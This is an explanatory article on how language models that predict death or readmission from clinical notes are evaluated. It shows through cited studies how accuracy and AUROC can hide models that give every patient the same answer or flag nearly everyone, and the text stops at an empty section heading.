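# Reliability of language models that predict patient outcomes from clinical notes

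## What these models do and how their errors are counted

Clinical notes are the free text that clinicians write in a patient's record. During a week-long hospital stay, they write a triage note, an admission note, daily progress notes, and a discharge summary that describes the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built language models (programs that learn patterns in text from very large collections of it) that use these notes to estimate what will happen to the patient next, most often whether the patient will die or return to hospital within a fixed number of days.

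These models are meant to help oncology teams decide, when someone with cancer goes home, how soon to see them again and whether a conversation about supportive care can wait until then. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, cite a series of 358 oncology inpatients discharged to rehabilitation, 74 of whom died within 30 days. A model that predicted survival for all 358 would be right for 79% of them but useless, because it would miss every death. Whether an evaluation can distinguish it from a model that identifies those 74 patients in advance depends mostly on how errors are counted.

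### What a note holds that coded data lack

The rest of the record is coded, or "structured", data: diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions, each in its own field with a fixed vocabulary. These are easy to compute with, but they give little detail about how a person is managing. Where a code records only heart failure, the note may add that the patient now sleeps upright in a chair, can't manage the stairs and lives alone. Functional status, symptom burden and response to treatment all bear on prognosis, but they often appear only in free text, as Zhan and colleagues point out. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* adds that codes alone cannot capture the clinician's reasoning.

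Clinical notes can record social problems that are missing from the coded fields of a patient's record, even though codes for them exist. ICD-10, the classification hospitals use to code diagnoses, includes "Z codes" for socioeconomic and psychosocial problems, but clinicians seldom use them, according to *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*. In *Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data*, researchers searched the records of patients with diabetes for seven kinds of social risk, including food insecurity and isolation. They found more affected patients when they read the notes as well as the coded fields, because clinicians had recorded some problems only in the notes.

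Clinical notes do not necessarily hold more information than structured data. The belief that they do rests on an often-repeated figure, that 80% of health-record data is unstructured, which *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* traces to business data. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) notes that clinical notes also contain autofilled text, templates and repeated documentation, which may carry little information about the outcome being predicted.

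*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical notes with coded data for predicting death within three months of discharge, using 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure in Paris. It compared models on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best text-only model reached 0.76, a simple regression on 41 coded variables reached 0.79, and a combination of the two reached 0.84. The difference between text and codes was not statistically significant, but the gain from combining them was. So in that cohort, the notes and the codes each contained useful information that the other lacked.

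### Where the outcome labels come from

To train or test a model, researchers need to know what happened to each patient. They compute this from dates in a database, very often MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), and rarely ask anyone to judge it.

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation of the MIMIC dataset. MIMIC-IV covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2008 and 2019. Researchers can use it after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement, which partly explains its popularity. According to *M3*, version 3.0 includes about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospitalizations. Its notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. The developers removed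 the whole Social History section from the summaries to protect patients' identities, so a model tested on MIMIC-IV lacks much of the social information that is supposed to be an advantage of notes.

Dates of death in MIMIC-IV come from hospital records and from the Massachusetts state registry, which the developers matched to patients by name, date of birth and social security number. The dataset omits deaths more than one year after a patient's last discharge. A patient who died in another state after discharge may well count as a survivor.

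Turning these dates into a label requires several decisions. Zhan and colleagues, who worked with MIMIC-IV patients with cancer, left out everyone who died in hospital. They started the clock at discharge or when the summary became available, whichever came later, and counted a death from any cause on days 1 to 90, so a patient who died on day 91 was labelled a survivor. For readmission, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, used the older MIMIC-III, which holds intensive care patients from the same hospital. They removed newborns and patients who died during the stay, and labelled an admission positive if the patient was readmitted within 30 days. They counted a return for a scheduled appointment as negative because they wanted to predict unexpected readmissions. Because the data come from one hospital, a patient readmitted to a different hospital would presumably count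 as negative too.

Most labels made this way are negative. The share of patients who have the outcome is called its prevalence. Huang and colleagues had 2,963 positive labels and 42,358 negative ones, or 6.5% positive. In the Paris cohort, about 11% of patients died within three months. In the cancer data, prevalence was 16.1% overall, ranging from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The less frequent outcome, which is usually the one that calls for action, is called the minority outcome.

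The classes are imbalanced because clinicians mostly send patients home when they judge them well enough, the label rules drop those who died before discharge, and the window is short. Across MIMIC-IV as a whole, 2.1% of hospital admissions end in death in hospital, while one-year mortality is 24.6%. A longer window or a sicker group raises the prevalence, but even among patients with pancreatic cancer, most were alive at 90 days.

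### From a note to a score

Language models predict patient outcomes from clinical notes in two main ways. The older one uses an encoder, a network that converts a passage of text into a list of numbers. Histories of this approach in the field usually start with ClinicalBERT, which first appeared in 2019.

Huang and colleagues began with BERT, a general-purpose encoder trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They trained it further on clinical notes, hiding some of the words and having the network fill them in, so that it learned the abbreviations and odd grammar of hospital writing. They then fine-tuned it on notes with readmission labels, adjusting its internal weights until its output fitted the labels as closely as possible. The last step of the calculation computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which the developers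 treat as the probability of readmission.

Notes are long, and ClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. So the developers cut each patient's notes into n chunks, scored every chunk, and combined the scores:

patient score = (highest chunk score + mean chunk score × n/2) / (1 + n/2)

Suppose a patient's notes are split into four chunks, one scoring 0.8 and three scoring 0.1. The mean is 0.275 and the patient's score is 0.45. With twenty chunks, one at 0.8 and nineteen at 0.1, the patient's score falls to 0.20. The formula keeps one high-scoring chunk from being averaged away in a long record, but gives it less weight as the record grows, on the theory that one of many chunks will score high by accident. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the score depend partly on how much was written about the patient.

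Fine-tuning matters a lot for encoders of this type. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared fully fine-tuned encoders with "frozen" ones, where only a small classifier on top learns from the labels. ClinicalBERT predicted in-hospital death from MIMIC-IV notes with an AUROC of 0.74 when frozen and 0.85 when fine-tuned.

The newer method uses a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, which produces text one token at a time. Researchers don't have to train it for the task. They write a prompt containing the note and a question, and take the model's answer as the prediction. The prompt is called "few-shot" if it starts with a few other patients' notes and their outcomes, and "zero-shot" if it includes no such examples.

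Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, answer POSITIVE for a patient predicted to be alive after 90 days and NEGATIVE for one predicted to die. They supplied the opening words of the reply and recorded the probability that the model would continue with each answer. The score is the probability of NEGATIVE divided by the sum of the two probabilities. If NEGATIVE has probability 0.3 and POSITIVE 0.6, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. They counted a patient as predicted to die if the score was 0.5 or above. Their few-shot prompts placed five other patients' summaries and outcomes before the patient's note, which lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens to about 16,000.

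This score measures how strongly the model favors one word over another, so it isn't a risk, though it looks like one. The phrasing of the question can change it a great deal. With one zero-shot wording, which did not explain what the two answers meant, the model predicted death for 69% of patients on average across the cancers. With a fuller wording and the same notes, it predicted death for 36%. Of these patients, 16% died.

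Other researchers use only the model's written answer. El Khettari and colleagues instructed their prompted models to output only 1 for death or 0 for survival. This gives no score, so there is no cut-off to adjust afterwards, and they reported no AUROC for these models. *COPE* (2025) uses discharge summaries to predict how stroke patients will be doing after 90 days, and its model writes out its reasoning before answering. Its developers had found that single-step prompts often returned free text or a mixture of formats.

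The two kinds overlap, since one can also fine-tune a generative model on patient records. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* reports that a fine-tuned version of the open model gpt-oss-120b clearly outperformed the untuned version and slightly outperformed a prompted GPT-5.

Published comparisons disagree about whether encoders or generative models predict better, though they are less contradictory than they look. *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) compared three encoders with twelve generative models on admission notes from MIMIC-IV. The best encoder had the patient's main diagnosis among its top 20 guesses 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the best zero-shot generative model, even though that encoder was given only the first 512 tokens of each note. But the task was to name discharge diagnoses from more than a thousand codes. This differs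 from predicting death or readmission, and it favours a model that has learned the hospital's coding habits from tens of thousands of examples.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *ClinicRealm*, tested newer and larger generative models on the yes-or-no outcomes and found that the best of them now outperformed the fine-tuned encoders. In predicting death in hospital from notes of the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.91 with no examples and GPT-5 reached 0.90, while GatorTron, the best fine-tuned encoder, reached 0.88. The gap was wider for 30-day readmission, with 0.88 for the best generative model against 0.76 for GatorTron in the earlier preprint. A strong generative model with no training on local patients can therefore rank patients by their risk of these outcomes at least as well as a fine-tuned encoder, but AUROC does not measure whether it flags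 the right patients.

### The four cells

Suppose 1,000 patients have just left hospital and 80 of them will die within 90 days, a prevalence of 8%. Model A predicts survival for everybody. Model B flags 194 patients as likely to die, including 56 of the 80 who die and 138 of the 920 who don't. Both models are invented, and the numbers are within the range of the real cohorts above.

Every patient falls into one of four cells, depending on what the model predicted and what happened.

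| Model A | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 920 |
| Total | 80 | 920 |

| Model B | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 138 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 782 |
| Total | 80 | 920 |

By convention, "positive" means having the outcome, even when the outcome is death. The 56 patients Model B correctly flagged are true positives, the 138 survivors it flagged are false positives, the 24 deaths it missed are false negatives, and the 782 survivors it did not flag are true negatives.

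Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 56/80, or 70%, for Model B and 0/80, or 0%, for Model A. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. It is 782/920, or 85%, for Model B and 920/920, or 100%, for Model A. Each measure is calculated from one column of the table, so recall covers only the patients who died and specificity covers only those who survived.

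Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It is calculated across a row. Model B flags 194 people and 56 of them die, so its precision is 29%. Model A flags no one, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Some software prints this as zero, which a reader could mistake to mean that the model flagged patients and was wrong every time.

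A model with 85% specificity can still be wrong about 71% of the people it flags if far more patients survive than die. In a group with 920 survivors and 80 deaths, it wrongly flags 15% of the survivors, or 138 people, and correctly flags 70% of the patients who die, or 56 people.

Combining these three measures into one loses information. For example, accuracy, the share of all patients a model classifies correctly, is higher for Model A (92%) than for Model B (83.8%), even though Model A is useless.

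### Thresholds and curves

A model that produces scores can make decisions only after someone sets a threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient. Lowering the threshold flags more patients, so recall rises or stays the same, specificity falls or stays the same, and precision usually drops. The 56 and the 138 in Model B's table come from one threshold, and another would give different counts for the same model.

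Researchers often want to evaluate a model's scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. They can do this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how the scores rank patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three survived, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The score of 0.9 is higher than all three survivors' scores, and 0.3 is higher only than 0.1, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. In the running example there are 80 × 920 = 73,600 such pairs. Model A gives every patient the same prediction, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's AUROC can't be calculated from its table, because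 the table shows a single threshold and AUROC depends on all of them.

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. With the same five patients, a threshold of 0.9 flags one person, correctly, so the model finds half the deaths at 100% precision. To catch the second death, the threshold has to drop to 0.3, where the model flags four people and precision is 50%. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each death found, which gives 0.75 here. Random flagging is right about as often as the outcome occurs, so the chance level for AUPRC equals the prevalence rather than 0.5, and an AUPRC is very hard to interpret without the prevalence. The chance level is 0.08 in the running example and 0.4 among these five patients.

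Neither area shows whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk (calibration) or whether acting on the flags does more good than harm (net benefit).

The 2019 ClinicalBERT paper reported both areas and also recall at a fixed precision of 80%, meaning that one flag in five is false. This third figure was meant to address alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them all. The paper calls this a fixed rate of false alarms, but the rate is a share of flagged patients, whereas "false positive rate" normally means a share of the patients who stay out of hospital. With discharge summaries as input, ClinicalBERT had an AUROC of 0.71, which is respectable for readmission, but its recall at 80% precision was 24%, so it missed about three readmissions in four. A simple word-count model had a recall of 22%. Both recall figures varied by more than ten percentage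 points between test runs, so ClinicalBERT's advantage is uncertain.

The 80% precision may also not hold at the full cohort's readmission rate of 6.5%. Huang and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.70, which is very hard to reconcile with the other two figures if only 6.5% of the test patients were readmitted. Together the numbers suggest that the test sets had a much larger share of readmissions, though the paper does not state it. If that share was one half, the same threshold would have a precision of about 22% among patients with the full cohort's readmission rate, and nearly four in five flags would be false alarms.

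## Accuracy, and models that give every patient the common answer

Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of patients with and without the outcome. When few patients have the outcome, accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on specificity.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Recall is the share of correct answers among patients with the outcome, and specificity is the share among the rest. Adding the two in proportion to the size of each group gives

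accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Model B's accuracy is 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.85, or 83.8%. Model A's accuracy is 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 1, or 92.0%.

At 85% specificity, Model B would be less accurate than Model A even if its recall were perfect. Its accuracy would be 78.2% if it missed every death and 86.2% if it found every death. The difference is eight points because the prevalence is 8%. A one-point change in specificity changes accuracy 11.5 times as much as a one-point change in recall.

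Model A's 92% is the majority baseline, the accuracy of predicting the common outcome for every patient. Compared with this baseline, each true positive adds one correct answer and each false positive removes one. Model B has 56 true positives and 138 false positives, so it gets 838 answers right instead of 920. A model therefore beats the majority baseline only if more than half of its flags are right, i.e. if its precision is above 50%.

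There is no clinical reason to demand that. With Model B's precision of 29%, a nurse who phones recently discharged patients would make three or four calls for each dying patient reached, and might gladly do so. So an accuracy below the baseline doesn't prove that a model is useless. An accuracy exactly equal to the baseline is more worrying, since the easiest way to get it is to flag nobody.

### Constant answers in the INSPECT benchmark

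Some real models behave like Model A. In *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on INSPECT, a dataset of 23,248 CT scans from 19,402 patients with suspected pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, usually a blood clot). The models had two to four billion parameters. Hospitals are interested in models this small because they can run them on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

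The researchers asked the models eight yes-or-no questions. One was whether the scan showed an embolism. The others were whether the patient would die in hospital within 1, 6 or 12 months, whether they would be readmitted within each of those periods, and whether they would develop pulmonary hypertension within 12 months. The models were given images assembled from slices of the scan, text that the researchers generated from coded records, or both, but no clinical notes. Each model returned an answer and a confidence score.

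Over the eight tasks, the model Qwen3.5 4B averaged an accuracy of 0.8845, an AUROC of 0.5000, an AUPRC of 0.1155 and an F1 of zero. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). Model B has an F1 of 0.41.

Together these four figures are the signature of a constant answer:

- An average F1 of zero means that the model had no true positives in any of the eight tasks.
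- An AUROC of exactly 0.5000 is what Model A gets by giving every patient the same score. Scores that varied at random would give something close to 0.5, such as 0.497 or 0.504.
- With identical scores the AUPRC equals the prevalence, so 0.1155 is also the average prevalence.
- The accuracy is 1 − 0.1155 = 0.8845, which is the majority baseline to the fourth decimal.

Qwen3.5 4B answered "no" for every patient, and its four scores were the same whether it received the scan, the text or both. MedGemma, a model specialized for medicine, had the same scores as Qwen on scans alone and nearly the same scores with the text added. Xue and colleagues call this majority-class collapse, meaning that a model gives all or nearly all patients the common answer. The same scores would also appear if the researchers' software recorded "no" whenever it couldn't read a model's reply. Xue and colleagues doubt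 that the models simply failed to follow the output format, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Gemma4 E2B had the opposite problem. On scans alone, its average accuracy was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.497. On the three mortality tasks, its accuracy equalled the share of patients who died, which means it predicted death for every patient.

| Mortality tasks in INSPECT | Input | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
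|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Scans and coded-record text | 0.898 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | Scans | 0.102 | 0.500 | 0.183 |
| Gemma4 E4B | Scans and coded-record text | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.305 |

Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma4 E2B were equally poor at identifying which patients would die, but Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy is 80 percentage points higher because it predicts "no" for everyone and most patients survived. F1 misleads in the other direction, giving Gemma4 E2B a score of 0.183 for flagging every patient. Gemma4 E4B is the only one of the three that could tell patients apart, yet its accuracy is nine points lower than Qwen3.5 4B's.

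The answer a model gives every patient can also change with the question. When asked to diagnose an embolism from the scan, Gemma4 E2B mostly answered "no". After the researchers added four example patients to the prompt, it answered "yes" for every patient.

### KAMELEON and readmission

*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes KAMELEON, a two-stage system that uses clinical notes. First, a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters reads a summary of the physicians' notes, information about similar past patients, and background from the medical literature, and writes a prediction with its reasoning. A conventional classifier then combines this output with coded data such as vital signs and diagnoses. The researchers tried several classifiers on patients from MIMIC-III.

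They give the prevalence of 30-day readmission as 403 of 10,031, or 4%, but these counts describe the training data. The test data, on which they measured performance, contain 2,425 samples with a prevalence of 3.8%, so only about 92 readmissions. A model that predicted no readmission for every patient would be 96.2% accurate on the test data.

| 30-day readmission | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
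|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting no readmission for anyone | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| KAMELEON without the written reasoning | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| KAMELEON with a neural network | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| KAMELEON with a balanced random forest | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

In this table, the more readmissions a model finds, the lower its accuracy. The neural network version has the highest accuracy that Datta and colleagues report in their main comparison, 0.91, but this is five points below the baseline, and the model misses about 66 of the 92 readmissions. The balanced random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a sample with equal numbers of patients from the two classes, finds about 73 of the 92. It flags about 540 patients, and roughly seven in eight are false alarms. It has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it is at least a usable starting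 point. Whether the extra readmissions it finds are worth the false alarms depends on what the hospital does for a flagged patient.

The researchers created the version without the written reasoning in an experiment that removed parts of the system and retrained it. Removing the reasoning cut recall from 0.77 to 0.06 and AUROC from 0.84 to 0.70, but accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.94. A developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the system had improved greatly.

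Datta and colleagues also tested three models by prompting them without fine-tuning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MedGemma and Llama3-Med42-8B. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), shows that the text these models received combined a summary of physicians' notes with lists of conditions, procedures and drugs, and that some hospital visits had no physician's note.

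In the results table, the prompted models have a recall of 67% to 93% and a specificity of only 7% to 36%. According to the discussion of the results in both versions, however, they found fewer than 30% of readmissions. The table is more believable because it also lists an accuracy of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When an outcome is rare, a model can only score that low by wrongly flagging most of the patients who don't have it. The only note-reading model with a recall under 30% was KAMELEON's fine-tuned first stage, at 28%.

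The prompted models mostly failed by flagging too many patients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 93% of the patients who were readmitted and 93% of those who weren't, so its flags did not help predict readmission.

These results have another problem, which the accuracy formula exposes. Solving it for prevalence gives

prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives (0.068 − 0.240) / (0.068 − 0.927), or 20%. Its AUPRC of 0.199 also implies a prevalence of about 20%, because its AUROC is at chance level. For KAMELEON with a neural network, the formula gives about 4%. The two can't have been scored on the same mix of patients, so the published comparison between prompted models and KAMELEON is unreliable on every measure that depends on prevalence, including accuracy and precision.

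The same prompted models also predicted whether patients would die in hospital, as 11.6% of the test patients did. MedGemma predicted death for 99% of the patients who died and 98% of those who survived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had predicted readmission for nearly everyone, predicted death for few patients and identified only 13% of those who died.

### GPT-4o and patients with kidney failure

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) reports another clear case of a model that flags nearly everyone. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients in MIMIC-III with acute kidney failure. Radiologists and nurses wrote most of this text, and physicians wrote about 10% of the notes. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the patient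 was at risk of dying in hospital.

It recognised 93% of the deaths and 13% of the survivors. Its accuracy was 53%, but on an artificially balanced test set. Of the 4,714 admissions in the cohort, 910 (19.3%) ended in death, and the researchers discarded survivors until the two groups were equal. With equal groups, accuracy is the average of 93% and 13%, and predicting the same outcome for every patient would score 50%.

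At the cohort's real prevalence, the same recall and specificity would give an accuracy of 0.193 × 0.93 + 0.807 × 0.13, or 28%, compared with 81% for predicting that every patient survives. The model would flag about 846 of the 910 patients who died and 3,309 of the 3,804 who survived. Its precision would be 20%, barely above the 19% death rate among all patients, so a "Yes" would give a doctor almost no information. A "No" would be slightly more informative, since about 11% of unflagged patients would die.

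Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues argue that a tendency to predict death can be an advantage in intensive care, where missing a deteriorating patient is worse than raising a false alarm. That is a fair argument for accepting many false alarms, but they also suggest that the model could pick out "a manageable subset of patients" for extra attention, and at these rates the subset would be 88% of the cohort.

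The wording of the prompt may be part of the problem. Its opening question was whether the patient was at "high risk" of death, but its instructions were to answer "Yes" if the note suggested that the patient was "at risk". Nearly everyone in intensive care with kidney failure is at some risk of dying, so "Yes" is a defensible answer even for patients who go on to survive.

The amount of alarming text also seems to have influenced the model's predictions. Notes for survivors it wrongly flagged averaged 1,812 tokens, compared with 922 for survivors it classified correctly. Many of the long notes contained many words such as "sepsis" and "intubation" and little about recovery. Notes for patients whose deaths it missed averaged only 461 tokens.

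The researchers then added conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer and is designed so that the set contains the true outcome for a chosen share of patients. They aimed for 90% and got 90.4%. But the sets contained the true outcome for 99.7% of the patients who died and only 81.1% of the survivors. Overall coverage, like accuracy, averages over the two classes, so it can meet its target even when coverage for one class is well below it. 67% of the sets contained both "death" and "survival", so they were certain to include the true outcome but didn't predict which it would be.

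### How training leads to a constant answer

Fine-tuning works by reducing a model's loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each patient, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what really happened, and these values are averaged over all patients.

If a model starts by giving each of the 1,000 patients in the running example a 50% risk of death, its loss is 0.693. If it then lowers every prediction to 8%, its loss drops to 0.279. It has removed 60% of the loss without learning anything about which patients will die. With a threshold of 0.5, it now flags nobody.

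Training finds this solution quickly because the survivors outnumber the deaths. When the shared prediction is 50%, each survivor lowers it as much as each death raises it, so with 920 survivors and 80 deaths, it falls. It stops falling at 8%, where the two effects balance. After that, the model can improve only by finding differences between patients' notes, which is much harder.

If the notes contained no information about prognosis, 8% for everyone would be the best possible prediction. A model fails if it still gives everyone 8% when the notes do contain such information. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why this happens. They split the total loss into a part from the majority and a much smaller part from the minority. They prove that under strong imbalance, each solution for the full data lies very close to a solution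 for the majority alone. Training approaches the majority-only solution first. The loss is almost flat near that solution, so each further step is tiny and the model may need a long time to move away from it.

In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained an image classifier on the majority until training converged, then continued on all the data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The network needed 469 more passes through the data on average to reach a solution that took the minority into account, although its weights changed by only 0.6% overall. Their experiments used images and tables, and a language model that has already learned a lot about medicine may reach such a solution sooner. But developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes, which leaves little time to reach it.

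Training in small batches makes the problem worse. The model updates its weights after each batch, and if a batch has 16 patients and the prevalence is 4%, about half of all batches contain no patient with the outcome. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) shows that this makes the rarer class's influence on the weights noisier, and that ordinary training is not guaranteed to reduce the loss for each class. Developers can counter the imbalance by giving the rarer class more weight or by resampling the data, as Datta and colleagues did, but this distorts the predicted risks.

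Fine-tuned language models can end up giving every input the most common answer. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) reports an example involving health claims, not clinical notes. After a few passes through a very small, imbalanced dataset, the encoder DeBERTa-v3 gave the majority answer for the entire test set with high confidence. Supplying it with retrieved evidence for each claim changed none of its answers.

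### How prompting leads to a constant answer

This explanation can't apply to Qwen3.5 4B or GPT-4o, because nobody trained them on these outcomes. A prompted model has no information about the prevalence unless the prompt states it. Its general training biases it towards one answer, and any match between that answer and the common outcome is partly luck.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used general questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer, to measure this leaning in 12 open models. All the models leaned moderately towards "no", but larger models and those tuned to follow instructions leaned less. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same preference for "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, but no clear pattern in German or Polish.

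In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found that four models leaned most strongly towards "no" on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. Offering the same two answers as options A and B reduced this preference, so the models were partly reacting to the word "no". If Qwen3.5 4B couldn't interpret the scans, this preference may be why it answered "no" to every one, but it doesn't explain why Gemma4 E2B answered "yes". GPT-4o was also tested in that study, yet it answered "Yes" for about 90% of the kidney patients in the balanced test. A general leaning towards "no" evidently doesn't predict how a model will answer a particular clinical question.

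The preference for "no" is not universal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short logic puzzles about words like "probably" and "might". Most of the models had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. Only 9 of the 29 scored better than chance.

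For a clinical model, this score is the lower of recall and specificity. Any model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero, regardless of prevalence. Model A scores 0 and Model B 70%. GPT-4o scores 13% on the kidney patients, and the two main versions of KAMELEON score 28% and 79%. The score is too crude for choosing a model because it gives missed deaths and false alarms equal weight, but it would have revealed every collapse described here.

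A model that strongly favors one answer may still contain information that its answers don't show. On a set of simple reading questions, one of Bhatt and Ivanova's models, Llama3.1-8B, gave the same answer about 91% of the time and was right 59% of the time. When the researchers measured its average preference for each word on 100 questions with known answers and subtracted that preference from the scores, accuracy rose to 88%. The correction kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of attempts to reuse it with a different model or prompt style, so a hospital would need to repeat the measurement whenever it changed either.

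Fine-tuning can also bring out such hidden ability. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), the small model Llama3.2-1B classified almost all patients as not at risk of diabetes when prompted without examples. After fine-tuning, it no longer gave nearly every patient the same answer, and it reached a modest AUROC of 0.64 on MIMIC-IV, the second highest of all the models compared.

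## Ranking patients by risk and deciding whom to flag

A model with an excellent AUROC can still be useless if its threshold for flagging patients is badly placed. It may give its highest scores to the patients who will die but flag nobody, because every score falls below the threshold.

### The same ranking with different decisions

Suppose two invented models score the same six patients, two of whom die.

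| Patient | Outcome | Model C's score | Model D's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Died | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Survived | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Survived | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Survived | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 6 | Survived | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Both models score the two patients who died above all four survivors, so both have an AUROC of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, Model C flags nobody, so its recall is 0%. Model D flags everybody, so its recall is 100% and its specificity is 0%. Thresholds of 0.3 for Model C and 0.9 for Model D would classify all six patients correctly.

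AUROC can't reveal the problem. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, but can move every patient below 0.5.

Developers who ask a generative model for a one-word answer are using a threshold too, even if they never chose one. According to *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), a model that gives its likelier answer in effect applies a threshold of 0.5 to the relative probability of the two answers. The paper's experiments used medical images, not clinical notes. MedGemma-27B had an AUROC of 0.921 on one task, but its default answers labelled practically every study abnormal. The best threshold for that task was 0.005, apparently on the score for "normal", and it gave a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 69.6%. In another task, the default answers had a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 10.8%. Raising the threshold to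 0.899 changed these to 74.0% and 81.9%.

A new threshold won't help if the ranking is poor. One way to check the ranking is to plot recall against the share of survivors flagged. A model that produces scores traces a curve on this plot, with one point for each threshold, while a set of yes-or-no answers is a single point. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compared the answers of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the curve of a model trained on heart tracings and clinical data, again without clinical notes. For mortality, both language models fell below the curve, so at a suitable threshold the trained model would have found more of the deaths with no more false alarms. Of four clinicians who did the same task, one was above the curve, one was about level with it and two were below.

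### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Model A, which predicts survival for everyone, scores 50%, and Model B, with a recall of 70% and a specificity of 85%, scores 77.5%. Any model that gives every patient the same answer scores 50%, however many patients survive. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when one class is rare.

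But balanced accuracy also builds in an assumption about how bad each kind of error is. In the running example of 80 deaths and 920 survivors, each missed death lowers recall by 1/80 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/920, so one missed death counts as much as 11.5 false alarms. At a prevalence of 16%, the ratio would be about 5. The ratio depends only on prevalence, not on how much harm a missed death or a false alarm does.

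Accuracy and balanced accuracy are also highest at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more patients. This raises accuracy only if more than half of them have the outcome, but it raises balanced accuracy if the share who have it is greater than the prevalence. So when 16% of patients die, accuracy is highest with the threshold where the risk of death is about 50%, and balanced accuracy is highest where the risk is about 16%. A hospital may want neither threshold, since its choice should depend on the consequences of missing a patient who will die and of flagging one who will survive.

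### Adding similar patients to the prompt

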